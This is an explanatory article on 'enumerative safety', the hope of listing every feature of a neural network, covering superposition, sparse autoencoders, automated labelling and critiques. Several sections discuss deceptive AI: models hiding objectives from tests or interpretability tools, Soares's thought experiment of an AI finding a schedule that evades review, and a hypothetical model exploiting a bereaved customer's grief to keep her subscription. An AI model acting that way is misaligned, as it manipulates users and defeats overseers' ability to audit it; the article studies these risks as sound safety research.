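# Enumerative safety as a goal of interpretability research: its rise and reassessment, 2022–2025

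## What are features, and how does a sparse autoencoder look for them?

Enumerative safety is the goal of listing every feature that a neural network represents and using the complete list to guarantee that the network will not behave dangerously. The AI company Anthropic sketched the idea in 2022, and a tool called the sparse autoencoder made the goal seem achievable for a while. By 2025, however, the tool's lists had proved incomplete, unstable and often no more useful than the results of simpler methods.

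### Activations, neurons and features

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each of its layers receives a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a token is called the layer's activation for that token. An activation of 512 numbers can be pictured as a point in a space of 512 dimensions.

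In many layers each number is the output of one unit, or neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single property of the text, such as French or legal language. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. An observer learns little from seeing such a neuron fire, so listing what the network represents takes more than going through its neurons one at a time.

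Researchers usually get around this by looking at directions in the activation space instead of single neurons. A direction is a weighted mixture of neurons. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen", as though one direction represented gender and another royalty. On this view, a feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the model represents as a direction. An activation is then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

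The definition of a feature is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, which also contains Anthropic's first sketch of enumerative safety, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as properties that humans can understand. They doubted this definition because a network might well use properties that nobody understands yet. They tentatively defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they acknowledged that this is slightly circular. This is awkward for a plan that needs a complete list of features, because whether the list is complete depends on the definition of what belongs on it.

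Features also act on one another, and a list of features does not show how. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) examines a feature that is active on tokens inside parentheses and leads the model to predict a closing parenthesis, and traces which features in earlier layers activate it. A set of features like this, together with the weights connecting them, is a circuit.

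### Superposition

A layer with 512 neurons can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network that could use more features than that must either drop some or let their directions overlap. In superposition, the network lets them overlap and so represents more features than it has dimensions. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others.

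Elhage and colleagues showed in September 2022 that this happens in a network small enough to understand fully. Their toy model starts from a made-up input $x$, a list of $n$ features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to get it back:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

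Here $h$ represents an activation, and each column of the matrix $W$ is the direction of one feature. The ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and $b$ is an adjustable offset. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on the features the experimenters marked as important.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model represents depends on sparsity. When the features are usually active, it represents only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80 percent sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the best the model can do is represent the two most important features, however sparse the data.

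An example with three features in two dimensions shows why. If the features are equally important and equally sparse, the best arrangement that uses superposition is an equilateral triangle, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature off the activation, the model measures how far $h$ points along that feature's direction. Two directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart overlap by the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. With the offset at zero and every active feature at strength 1, the readings are as follows.

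| Active features | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the feature is recovered perfectly. With two active, each is recovered at half its true strength. With all three active, the directions cancel and nothing is recovered. The scheme therefore works only when features are rarely active together. If each feature is independently active 5 percent of the time, about one in twenty of the inputs with any active feature has more than one. If each is active half the time, more than half of them do. Training balances the benefit of storing an extra feature against the interference it causes, and sparsity reduces that interference.

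Real models have far more dimensions than this. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$, so features can overlap much less than they do in the triangle. This makes superposition in large models plausible but does not establish it, and Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear how much of their result would carry over.

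Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since five directions cannot share two neurons without each neuron taking part in several features. But neurons can become polysemantic for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single neuron, either on or off, and four features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. The model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. Because of this reasoning and failed attempts to train networks with one meaning per neuron, the group switched to decomposing ordinary networks after training.

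### The sparse autoencoder

In the toy model, the experimenters chose $x$ and could read $W$. For a real model, they have only the activations $h$, and must work out from those which directions the model uses and how strongly each is present. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning. It requires recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one, which becomes feasible on the assumption that nearly all the numbers in the long list are zero.

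A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a cheap approximate way to do it. It is a small, separate network that researchers train on a very large number of activations from one place in the model. Written with $h$ for the activation, the standard form in Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, has two steps:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

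The encoder turns the activation into a much longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero. Each entry is a latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per latent, each multiplied by that latent's value. These directions are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and together they make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity small:

$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

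The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the squared size of the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second term penalizes the total activity of the latents, with a strength $\lambda$ that the experimenter sets. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking every latent and lengthening every direction to compensate.

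The triangle shows why finding features depends mostly on the penalty. Suppose one feature is active at a time, at strength 1, and the first feature's direction runs horizontally. A dictionary of four arrows (up, down, left and right) and a dictionary of the three true directions can both rebuild every activation perfectly, so reconstruction error alone can't distinguish them. But the true directions always use one latent at strength 1, for a total of 1, whereas the four arrows use two latents for the second and third features, at 0.5 and about 0.87, for a total of about 1.37. The penalty is therefore lower for the true directions. Whether this holds in a real model depends on whether the model's features are sparse.

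An SAE has a fixed number of latents, called its dictionary size, but only some are active (above zero) on a given token. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, went up to about 34 million on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, or less than one in 100,000. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set the number of active latents directly with a variant called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. TopK also drops the sparsity penalty, which shrinks every latent's value. In all these designs the researchers choose the dictionary size in advance, so an SAE with a million latents is not evidence that the model has a million features.

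### Labels and probes

Training produces latents with numbers but no names, and 34 million are too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use another language model to label them. This method dates to May 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the older GPT-2. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly.

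Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the procedure to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They run about 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each latent is active. They then show a language model 40 short passages that activate the latent, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask for a description. One latent, active on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", was labelled as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. A scoring model then receives the label and a fresh mix of passages, and predicts which of them activate the latent. The labelling step costs about 200 dollars per million latents.

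The labels are not always reliable, and a safety case based only on them would repeat their errors. Gao and colleagues describe a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored highly under OpenAI's original method, because that method gave too little weight to false positives. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports that even the most confident of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons had high error rates and little or no causal effect. Some latents are also easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model more likely to produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

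The main rival to the SAE is the linear probe, a much older and simpler method. A linear probe is a classifier that learns from human-labelled examples to read one chosen property from an activation. For a yes-or-no property, it computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds an offset, and turns the result into a probability. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network, since they measure the network without changing it. Each probe tests whether information about one factor is present at that point, so someone has to name the factor first. *LPASS* (2025) describes the characteristics as "predefined and known in advance". An SAE needs no labels for training and could in principle find a property that nobody had thought to look for, which is why hopes for a complete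 list rested on SAEs rather than probes.

### The missing answer key

In the toy model, the experimenters defined the features themselves, so Elhage and colleagues could describe superposition there as the "ground truth" and not just a useful interpretation. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, which is why researchers need an SAE to look for them.

Researchers therefore rely on stand-ins, chiefly how well the SAE rebuilds activations and how few latents it uses. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of success, found none satisfactory, and fell back on a mixture that included reading through the features by hand. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a guide but acknowledged that they had no gold standard. The loss can mislead. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both point out that a dictionary of unlimited size, with one active latent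 at a time, could hold a separate entry for every possible activation and rebuild each one perfectly while explaining nothing.

The same failure can occur at finite size. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial 100-dimensional activations, each made by adding together a few of 3,200 known directions. The SAEs were given the correct dictionary size and target number of active latents. Three designs explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the true directions. The test is severe, with 32 features per dimension, but success was possible, since TopK recovered nearly all of the directions in one of the settings.

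Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger artificial benchmark, with features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies, because they judged tests on real language models too noisy to distinguish SAE designs. They too found a design that rebuilt activations better by exploiting the noise from superposition, without learning the true features. Using such artificial data means assuming that activations are sums of feature directions. A pass would therefore show only that the method works if real activations have that structure, though a failure reveals a problem with the SAE whatever real models are like.

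## What did Anthropic propose in 2022 and 2023?

The hope of reading a whole network, part by part, is older than the sparse autoencoder. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, already had this hope when he led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger (2019) reported in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that Olah compared the work to turning a compiled program back into source code. Olah thought the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but that people could understand it if they were willing to inspect every neuron.

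Olah wanted this mainly for auditing. Before releasing a model, its developers would check what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous, they would discard the model and try again. His team practised with a game in which one researcher altered a network, for example so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher had to work out the alteration without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger added the condition, which still matters, that the AI must not be trying to deceive the auditors' tools.

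Two later texts moved closer to the idea of a complete list. In *Interpretability*, a prompt for a 2021 call for proposals from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Olah divided possible failures into known and unknown safety problems, and asked for research that would let auditors catch the ones nobody had anticipated. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) separated "best-case" from "worst-case" transparency. For best-case transparency, researchers pick a piece of the model and work out what it does, while for worst-case transparency they must determine whether some property exists anywhere in the model, so understanding most of the pieces isn't enough.

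Hubinger ranked the problems by difficulty, with understanding individual parts as the easiest. The fourth level was worst-case inspection, but only of models that are not deceptive, meaning models that don't cooperate with training in order to look safe. At the sixth level, the tools would stay accurate even after developers had trained a model against them, and he would start to believe that solving alignment was achievable. He thought deceptive models were even harder, since such a model could adopt a policy as simple as not thinking about deception very often.

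### From every input to every feature

Later in 2022, Elhage and colleagues set out their own version in a section of *Toy Models of Superposition* called "The Strategic Picture of Superposition". They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, but admitted that it was unclear how to show this. Testing alone can't show it, because testers can try only a finite number of inputs and the claim covers every input the model could receive.

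Anthropic proposed checking a network's features instead of its inputs. Nobody can go through all possible inputs, but a network of fixed size may have a finite, if enormous, number of features, connected by weights that stay the same whatever the input. If researchers could list every feature, they could check whether a statement holds for each one. The paper calls this having a "universal quantifier" (the logician's term for "for all") over the fundamental units of the network's computation, and says it would be a significant step towards saying that certain types of circuits don't exist.

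A complete list would also help with what the paper calls "unknown unknowns", because someone reading it might find a capability that nobody had suspected. Elhage and colleagues wrote that enumeration would fully cover a network's behaviour "in a sense", but they did not explain this important qualification.

The obvious way to use such a list would be to look for a deception feature and hope not to find one. In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues say that this isn't quite what they want, because a model that represents the world will have to represent bad behaviour too. A model that can summarise a novel about a con man, for instance, presumably needs some representation of lying. They suggest a subtler claim, that the deception features take no part in certain circuits. Write $D$ for the set of all deception features on the list and $C$ for the set of features taking part in the circuits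 of concern. The simple claim and the subtler one are then:

$$D = \varnothing \qquad \text{and} \qquad D \cap C = \varnothing$$

The subtler claim is much more likely to be true of a capable model, but it is harder to check. Someone with a list of features would still have to decide which ones concern deception and which circuits matter, and then trace those circuits well enough to know what is in them. The circuits appear in the footnote only as X, Y and Z, and the whole claim appears only as something that "may be possible" to build.

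Circuits are also hard to trace because networks can compute in superposition as well as store features in it, as the same paper demonstrated. Elhage and colleagues trained small models to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using a hidden layer of 40 neurons. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. Each neuron worked on a single feature when features were usually active, but every neuron worked on many when each feature was active only one time in a thousand, and the models still computed a useful approximation. One neuron's weights then belong to several circuits, so researchers can't identify a circuit from the weights without first separating the features.

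### Listing features and undoing superposition

Elhage and colleagues treated listing the features and undoing superposition as the same problem. If a network has no superposition and each feature has its own neuron, researchers can list the features by going through the neurons. Conversely, if researchers know the direction of every feature, they can use compressed sensing, a set of mathematical methods for recovering a long list of numbers, mostly zeros, from a shorter list, to "unfold" each activation into the activation of a larger network with a neuron for every feature.

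The triangle of three features in two dimensions illustrates unfolding. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the toy model's own readout recovers each at only half strength. Someone who knows the three directions can recover the correct strengths, exactly 1, 1 and 0, by finding the non-negative strengths that add up to the observed activation and have the smallest total. But if all three features are active and cancel out, both methods find nothing. Unfolding works when few enough features are active together, so the paper claims only that it works "with high probability", which falls somewhat short of the plan's aim of showing that something never happens.

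Superposition also rules out the most natural way of compiling the list, which is to find one interpretable direction, remove it from the activations, and search what is left for the next. Because the directions overlap, removing one feature also removes part of several others.

Superposition also makes cruder safety checks less reliable. A researcher might test for manipulation by measuring whether a new activation points in a similar direction to activations from known examples of deceptive behaviour. But unrelated features overlap in superposition, so the similarity could be accidental. Undoing superposition would therefore help even a researcher who had given up on listing every feature.

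How long would the list be? Compressed sensing gives a rough upper limit. In various settings, recovering $n$ features from $m$ dimensions, with at most $k$ active at a time, requires $m$ to be at least of the order of $k \log(n/k)$. At the toy model's sparsity $S$, $k$ is roughly $(1-S)n$, and the requirement becomes:

$$m \gtrsim -\,n(1-S)\log(1-S)$$

For a given sparsity, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, even though the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially. Elhage and colleagues considered this good news, but the proportion depends heavily on how rare the features are. If each feature is active one time in a thousand instead of one time in twenty, the limit rises about 22-fold. At one time in a million, it rises about 11,000-fold. Features that rare are plausible. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models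 have learned about several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. This is a limit, not an estimate, and its connection to real models is loose. Still, it suggests that a complete list of features might be very long and consist largely of features that are rarely active.

### Three routes and their costs

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to remove superposition or work around it. They thought all three were possible if an uncompetitive model was acceptable, but very difficult for modern large language models.

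One proposal was to build models without superposition. This is simple in the toy models, where a penalty on the total activity of the hidden layer removes superposition, in effect by dropping the less important features. But removing it reduces performance, possibly by a lot for a fixed number of neurons, because superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that competitive models without superposition might be possible, because models are limited by computation rather than by their number of neurons. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks on each token, so it can have many more neurons for about the same computation. Neurons for Harry Potter, for example, can stay idle while the model processes a scientific paper. Superposition also takes advantage of the fact that most features are unused on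 any given token, so mixture-of-experts models should need less of it. Elhage and colleagues did not claim that this was the right path.

Anthropic's researchers were also encouraged that superposition appeared and disappeared in sharp transitions in their experiments. This meant there may be conditions under which a model has no superposition, rather than just less. Such a model would be useful even if it were uncompetitive, since researchers would know its features and could use them as a reference when studying ordinary models.

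The second route leaves the model alone and looks for its feature directions after training. Mathematicians call a set of directions with more members than the space has dimensions an overcomplete basis, and the sparse autoencoder is one method of searching for it. Nothing happens to the model's performance, which is the great attraction. The paper listed four things that get harder:

- Nobody knows how many features to look for. In a model with one feature per neuron, the number of neurons answers the question.
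- The features found are "virtual neurons", which do not correspond to the parts the network is actually built from. Researchers have to bridge that gap before they can explain a computation.
- The engineering is enormous. For a truly large language model, the starting point might be a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, which researchers would then try to decompose into a set of features perhaps a thousand or more times larger than the set of neurons.
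- Training no longer helps. When developers train a model to avoid superposition, interference between features pushes in the same direction. Afterwards, whatever superposition the training produced is fixed.

Counting is the most serious of these problems for enumerative safety, because no one can tell when a list of unknown length is complete. Anthropic still took this approach in 2023.

The remaining possibility was a hybrid, in which developers change the model just enough to make the later search easier. The paper argues that they should be able to reduce superposition slightly with almost no effect on performance. Training should settle at a level of superposition where a small change in either direction makes no difference to the loss, because otherwise the model would have used more or less of it. Larger reductions would presumably hurt performance, and someone still has to carry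 out the search.

Elhage and colleagues also warned against relying on explanations that cover only a narrow range of text. Their toy models often arranged features so that those occurring together were at right angles, and only features that rarely occurred together overlapped. A model could therefore appear to have no superposition on a narrow range of text, and researchers might understand it fairly well there using what they called a local basis. But a safety claim has to hold for every input the model meets, including inputs unlike any in its training data, and they thought local bases were unlikely to provide that. A researcher who had explained a model's directions on legal contracts could not be sure that the explanation would hold in a conversation about medicine.

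### Olah's "north star"

In 2023 Olah restated the goal twice, and both times he made the footnote's caveat part of the main claim. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published on 26 February, Olah (2023) said he most wanted safety work to provide a statement that a model will never deliberately do X in any situation. His best guess at how to get it was to show that no feature takes part in the model deliberately doing X, which is a claim about circuits. He called this "wild and kind of crazy" and "a spiritual North Star", and said it was nowhere near achievable at the time.

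He named superposition and scale as the two big obstacles, and was much more worried about superposition, because it was unclear how anyone could know they had found every feature. A feature might be active very rarely, in a direction nobody had looked at, and the model might behave completely differently when it was active.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) followed on 24 May 2023. It describes itself as an informal note that collects hopes scattered through earlier papers. It again calls the plan a "north star", but says it has "a significant chance of not working" and describes the central idea as "vague, highly speculative". These caveats are nearly as harsh as the harshest criticisms of enumerative safety.

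The essay explains more clearly than the 2022 paper why the claim is unusual for machine learning. The field normally deals in averages over a known distribution of data, whereas "a model will never lie" concerns the worst case, out of distribution. Olah thought the problem might be easier if safety researchers only needed to rule out deliberate failures, but he found it very unclear how to capture "deliberate". If researchers could solve both superposition and scale, a complete set of features might give them something to enumerate over that covers all of a model's behaviour "in some sense". Like the 2022 paper, the essay doesn't explain that qualification.

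Olah also preferred to start from small parts because, he argued, anyone who looks for a hypothesis from the top down will often find illusory support for it. For example, an image model may have a dog-head detector in one layer and detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before. A linear probe trained to find dogs will succeed in the earlier layer by combining those detectors, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the layer has a dog-head feature. This is a fair warning about interpreting a probe's success, though it doesn't show that probes are bad at detecting dogs.

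### Millions of features, and who would read them

Even if someone solved superposition, a large model might have millions or billions of features, too many for anyone to read through. Much of *Interpretability Dreams* is about this problem.

Its main answer is that features come in families. Image models contain sets of near-identical detectors that differ only in orientation, scale or hue, and the weights connecting them vary in the same regular way. An earlier Anthropic study of language models had found neurons that seemed to respond to a particular token in a particular language, which could be a family that varies by token and language. Olah compared this to a large database, which has too many entries to read but can be understood through its structure. Features make an unmanageably large space of activations tractable, and he hoped that if there were too many features, researchers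 could make those tractable too by finding structure among them. The weights might reveal this structure without much human help, since related features tend to be more strongly connected.

Universality, meaning that different networks learn the same features, would also help because work on one model would carry over to the next. Researchers might eventually compile something like a periodic table of features. If networks mostly learn different features, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah thought universality was likely to hold at least to some extent.

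The evidence for both ideas came largely from image models. Olah acknowledged this and expected that language models had similar structure hidden by superposition. He may be right, but his answers to the problem of scale then depended on solving superposition first. It is also unclear whether families are enough for a guarantee, because researchers would check only a few members of each family and assume the rest behave alike. A safety claim that a model will never do something must also cover any member that behaves differently.

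The other answer was to have AI interpret the models. Olah regarded OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to explain neurons, published earlier that month, as an interesting proof of concept, and he thought there was a significant chance that automation would prove very important. AI was improving exponentially, and interpretability might have to use it to keep up. He was still reluctant, partly for aesthetic reasons, and compared the result to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no human can follow. His more serious objection was that auditors who rely on one AI to certify another need a reason to trust the first, and the ways around this problem might make interpretability fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods. He preferred a version that humans could carry out alone, but conceded that it might not be enough.

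### Where the name came from

Neither "The Strategic Picture of Superposition" nor *Interpretability Dreams* uses the phrase "enumerative safety". Academic readers may know it best from the September 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders by Cunningham and colleagues, who ended by calling enumerative safety "an ambitious dream" and crediting the idea to Elhage and colleagues. They hoped their technique was a step towards this goal, which for them included explaining the model's computations in terms humans can understand.

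*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 17 August 2023) had already attributed the phrase "enumerative safety" to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and argued that the strategy was "doomed from the start". Charbel-Raphaël's definition differs from the one Cunningham and colleagues gave a month later. In his version, researchers simply inspect the listed features for any related to dangerous capabilities or intentions. His main objection is that a feature is not good or bad in itself, since being able to recognise a gun does not make a model dangerous.

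Elhage and colleagues had made much the same point in their footnote, as a reason for moving from features to circuits. Charbel-Raphaël knew of the circuit version from Olah's essay, but he thought it was the same idea in different terms and would not work either.

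## Would a complete list of features rule out dangerous behaviour?

Developers can already check a model more easily by testing how it behaves. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests can support only some safety claims. Tests can show that a model has a capability and put bounds on its bias, but they can't show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one.

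Testing falls short of a universal claim even when the model hides nothing. Suppose a model passes $n$ independent tests without a single failure. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the largest failure rate $p$ still compatible with that result satisfies:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A million tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations, and even this limit holds only if the conversations resemble the tests. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices accept probabilistic evidence, but Seth and Sankarapu argue that engineers in those fields know the failure modes fairly well and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions the products will meet. Advanced AI has no comparable limits yet.

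A complete list of features would avoid this sampling problem, so Anthropic's researchers found the plan attractive despite their doubts about it.

### The argument in five premises

Neither Elhage and colleagues nor Olah wrote out the whole argument. It needs at least these premises:

1. The model's computation divides into a definite set of features.
2. The method finds all of them.
3. Every label is correct.
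4. Dangerous behaviour needs features or circuits that an inspector can recognise in the list.
5. The list still holds on inputs that nobody sampled.

Suppose all five premises are true, and an inspector goes through the list, traces the circuits and finds nothing dangerous. If the model still manipulated a user on some input, a recognisable feature or circuit would have to be involved (premise 4). Its features would be on the list (premises 1 and 2), even if the input was unlike any the researchers had sampled (premise 5), and their labels would be right (premise 3). The inspector would then have found the problem. Since the inspector found nothing, the model never manipulates anyone.

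The reasoning is valid, but it needs every premise.

### An arbitrary or incomplete list

A model may have no single correct set of features, and researchers may be able to divide its computation in several equally good ways. Each list could still be complete, just as a list of a country's counties and a list of its river basins both cover all of its land. But one team's list might include a feature for deception while another's doesn't, and an inspector would need some reason to treat its absence from the second list as evidence that the model won't deceive. It would be worse if part of the computation weren't made of features at all, since no list would cover that part.

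Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had called enumerative safety doomed in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, also complained that the field still had no definition of its central idea, the feature. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out that nobody has established that AI reasons through specific processes that people can understand. If these critics are right, the entries on a list may still work as detectors, but researchers would have to show this by experiment for each one.

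If the features are definite but the method misses some, researchers can still say that the model has a certain feature, but not that it lacks one. If a model had 34 million features and a method found 99.9 percent of them, 34,000 would be missing, and a single one could be enough to defeat the guarantee. The missing features would probably be disproportionately rare ones, because a method that learns from examples has the most trouble with those.

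### Reading 34 million labels

Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents. Suppose, generously, that each one is a feature with a label. At one minute per label, reading them all would take about 567,000 hours, or a year's work for about 280 people. Automated labelling, at the 200 dollars per million latents mentioned earlier, would cost about 6,800 dollars.

Labelling errors are harder to deal with. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, the list contains 340,000 wrong labels and nobody knows which they are. Most of these errors will do no harm. But if the model has 100 dangerous features and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 have correct labels is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. If the labeller also marks one harmless feature in a thousand as dangerous, people have about 34,000 false alarms to investigate.

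Dangerous features may also be harder to label than ordinary ones. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* raises the question of how anyone would find a feature such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, which should hardly ever be active in ordinary use. Automated labelling needs examples of the feature active, and the procedure described earlier takes 40 of them from 10 million tokens of text. A feature active once in a billion tokens has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in that sample, and collecting 40 examples would take around 40 billion tokens.

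If only the labelling fails, the dangerous feature is still on the list. Someone might find it by checking which latents are active when the model misbehaves, but they could do this only after the misbehaviour had occurred.

Olah's answer to the problem of scale was that features came in families. If the average family had 1,000 members, 34 million features would form 34,000 families, and one person could read a label for each family in under four months. This would save a lot of time for anyone who wants to understand the model, but it is less useful for guaranteeing that the model is safe. If one member of a family of 1,000 behaves differently from the rest, an inspector who checks ten members at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it.

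The other answer was to have AI label the features, which raised Olah's question of why anyone should trust the AI. Anthropic later published a partial reply in a sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a given setting). In the sketch, the labelling is done by a weaker model that had not triggered any of the company's tests for the ability to sabotage its work. Such a model is less likely to mislead the auditors on purpose, but it may also be less able to understand what a stronger model represents.

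Segerie was unimpressed by labelling for a different reason. Several research groups had already built tools to label the neurons of image models automatically, but most neurons could not be described simply, and in his view the work had not changed how anyone makes image models safer in practice. A list of features might do better, since many neurons are polysemantic, but labels don't make a model safe unless someone knows how to use them.

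### Manipulation without a manipulation feature

Even a complete list of features with perfect labels might not reveal dangerous behaviour, because harmless features can combine to produce it. Suppose a customer writes to a model that handles cancellations for a music service, asking to close the account she shared with her late mother. Three features are active: one for bereavement, one for the fact that her saved playlists will disappear at midnight, and one for the company's instruction to keep customers where possible. All three are useful. The model needs to recognise bereavement to be tactful, for instance, and the customer would want to know about the playlists.

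The model chooses between two replies to the customer. A plain confirmation always scores 2.5. The other reply tells her that her mother's playlists will be gone for good tonight and asks whether she really wants to lose those too. It scores 1 point for each of the three features that is active, so it outscores the confirmation only when all three are active. The model then uses the customer's grief to keep her subscription. No feature stands for manipulation, and an inspector who checked every feature and every pair of features would find nothing wrong.

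Checking larger combinations quickly becomes impossible. The number of pairs among 34 million features is:

$$\frac{(3.4 \times 10^7)^2}{2} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{14}$$

An inspector who spent one minute on each pair would need nearly 5 billion working years to check them all. Labelling the pairs automatically, at the same price per item as for single latents, would cost about 116 billion dollars. The music-service example depends on three features at once, and there are about $6.6 \times 10^{21}$ triples. Many combinations never occur, and the model's weights would rule out others, but someone would have to work out which ones.

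In March 2023, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares had argued more generally, in *Deep Deceptiveness*, that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If deceiving its operators would serve an AI's goals, that is a fact about the AI's situation, and a system that is good at exploiting useful facts may well exploit this one. In his story, developers have trained an AI not to think about evading review. It notices delays in its orders to a laboratory, recasts the problem as an abstract search, and finds a schedule that happens to avoid review. No single step is deceptive, and the developers can't train the AI out of looking at problems from a new angle without crippling it. Soares calls the story's details implausible, and it is a thought experiment, not evidence about any existing model.

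Segerie used Soares's argument and added that the properties worth worrying about are high-level abilities. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, probably draws on features for the date, the place and what its users need. None of these features looks alarming, and a model without them would be less useful. Some of the danger may also come from outside the model. A model that can look up instructions and follow them has the same features whether it is reading a cookbook or a manual for an attack.

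Olah could answer that his claim concerned circuits and covered only deliberate failures. A model that deliberately manipulates someone presumably represents the effect it wants to have on that person, and an inspector could look for that representation and trace its connections. This is the best reply available, but it leaves out cases like the music service, where the model adds up scores and may not represent any such effect, which leaves the customer no better off. If an inspector can't recognise danger from the parts, a complete and accurate list still shows what a model represents, but not what it will never do.

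*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a direct reply to Segerie, is more hopeful. It grants that listing everything is probably too difficult and resource-intensive, but expects large-scale behaviour to be partly independent of small-scale detail. Engineers can tell whether a bridge is stable without tracking the vibrations of its crystals. Deception is a large-scale behaviour, and if only a few such behaviours are active on any token, checking each token might take little compute. Considering only active latents does make the numbers more manageable. Claude 3 Sonnet has fewer than 300 active on an average token, which gives fewer than 45,000 pairs to consider.

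The author calls this a "plausible myth" and does not claim that it is more likely than not. Checking each token as the model runs could catch deception when it happens, whereas enumerative safety was meant to show in advance that deception would never happen.

### Does a guarantee need a short explanation?

Hendrycks and Hiscott object to starting from small parts. They regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact weakly and produce behaviour that isn't apparent in any one of them. Meteorologists, for comparison, forecast the weather without tracking individual molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but a useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to hold in mind, perhaps under a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that if such a short explanation were possible, developers could probably have built a far smaller model.

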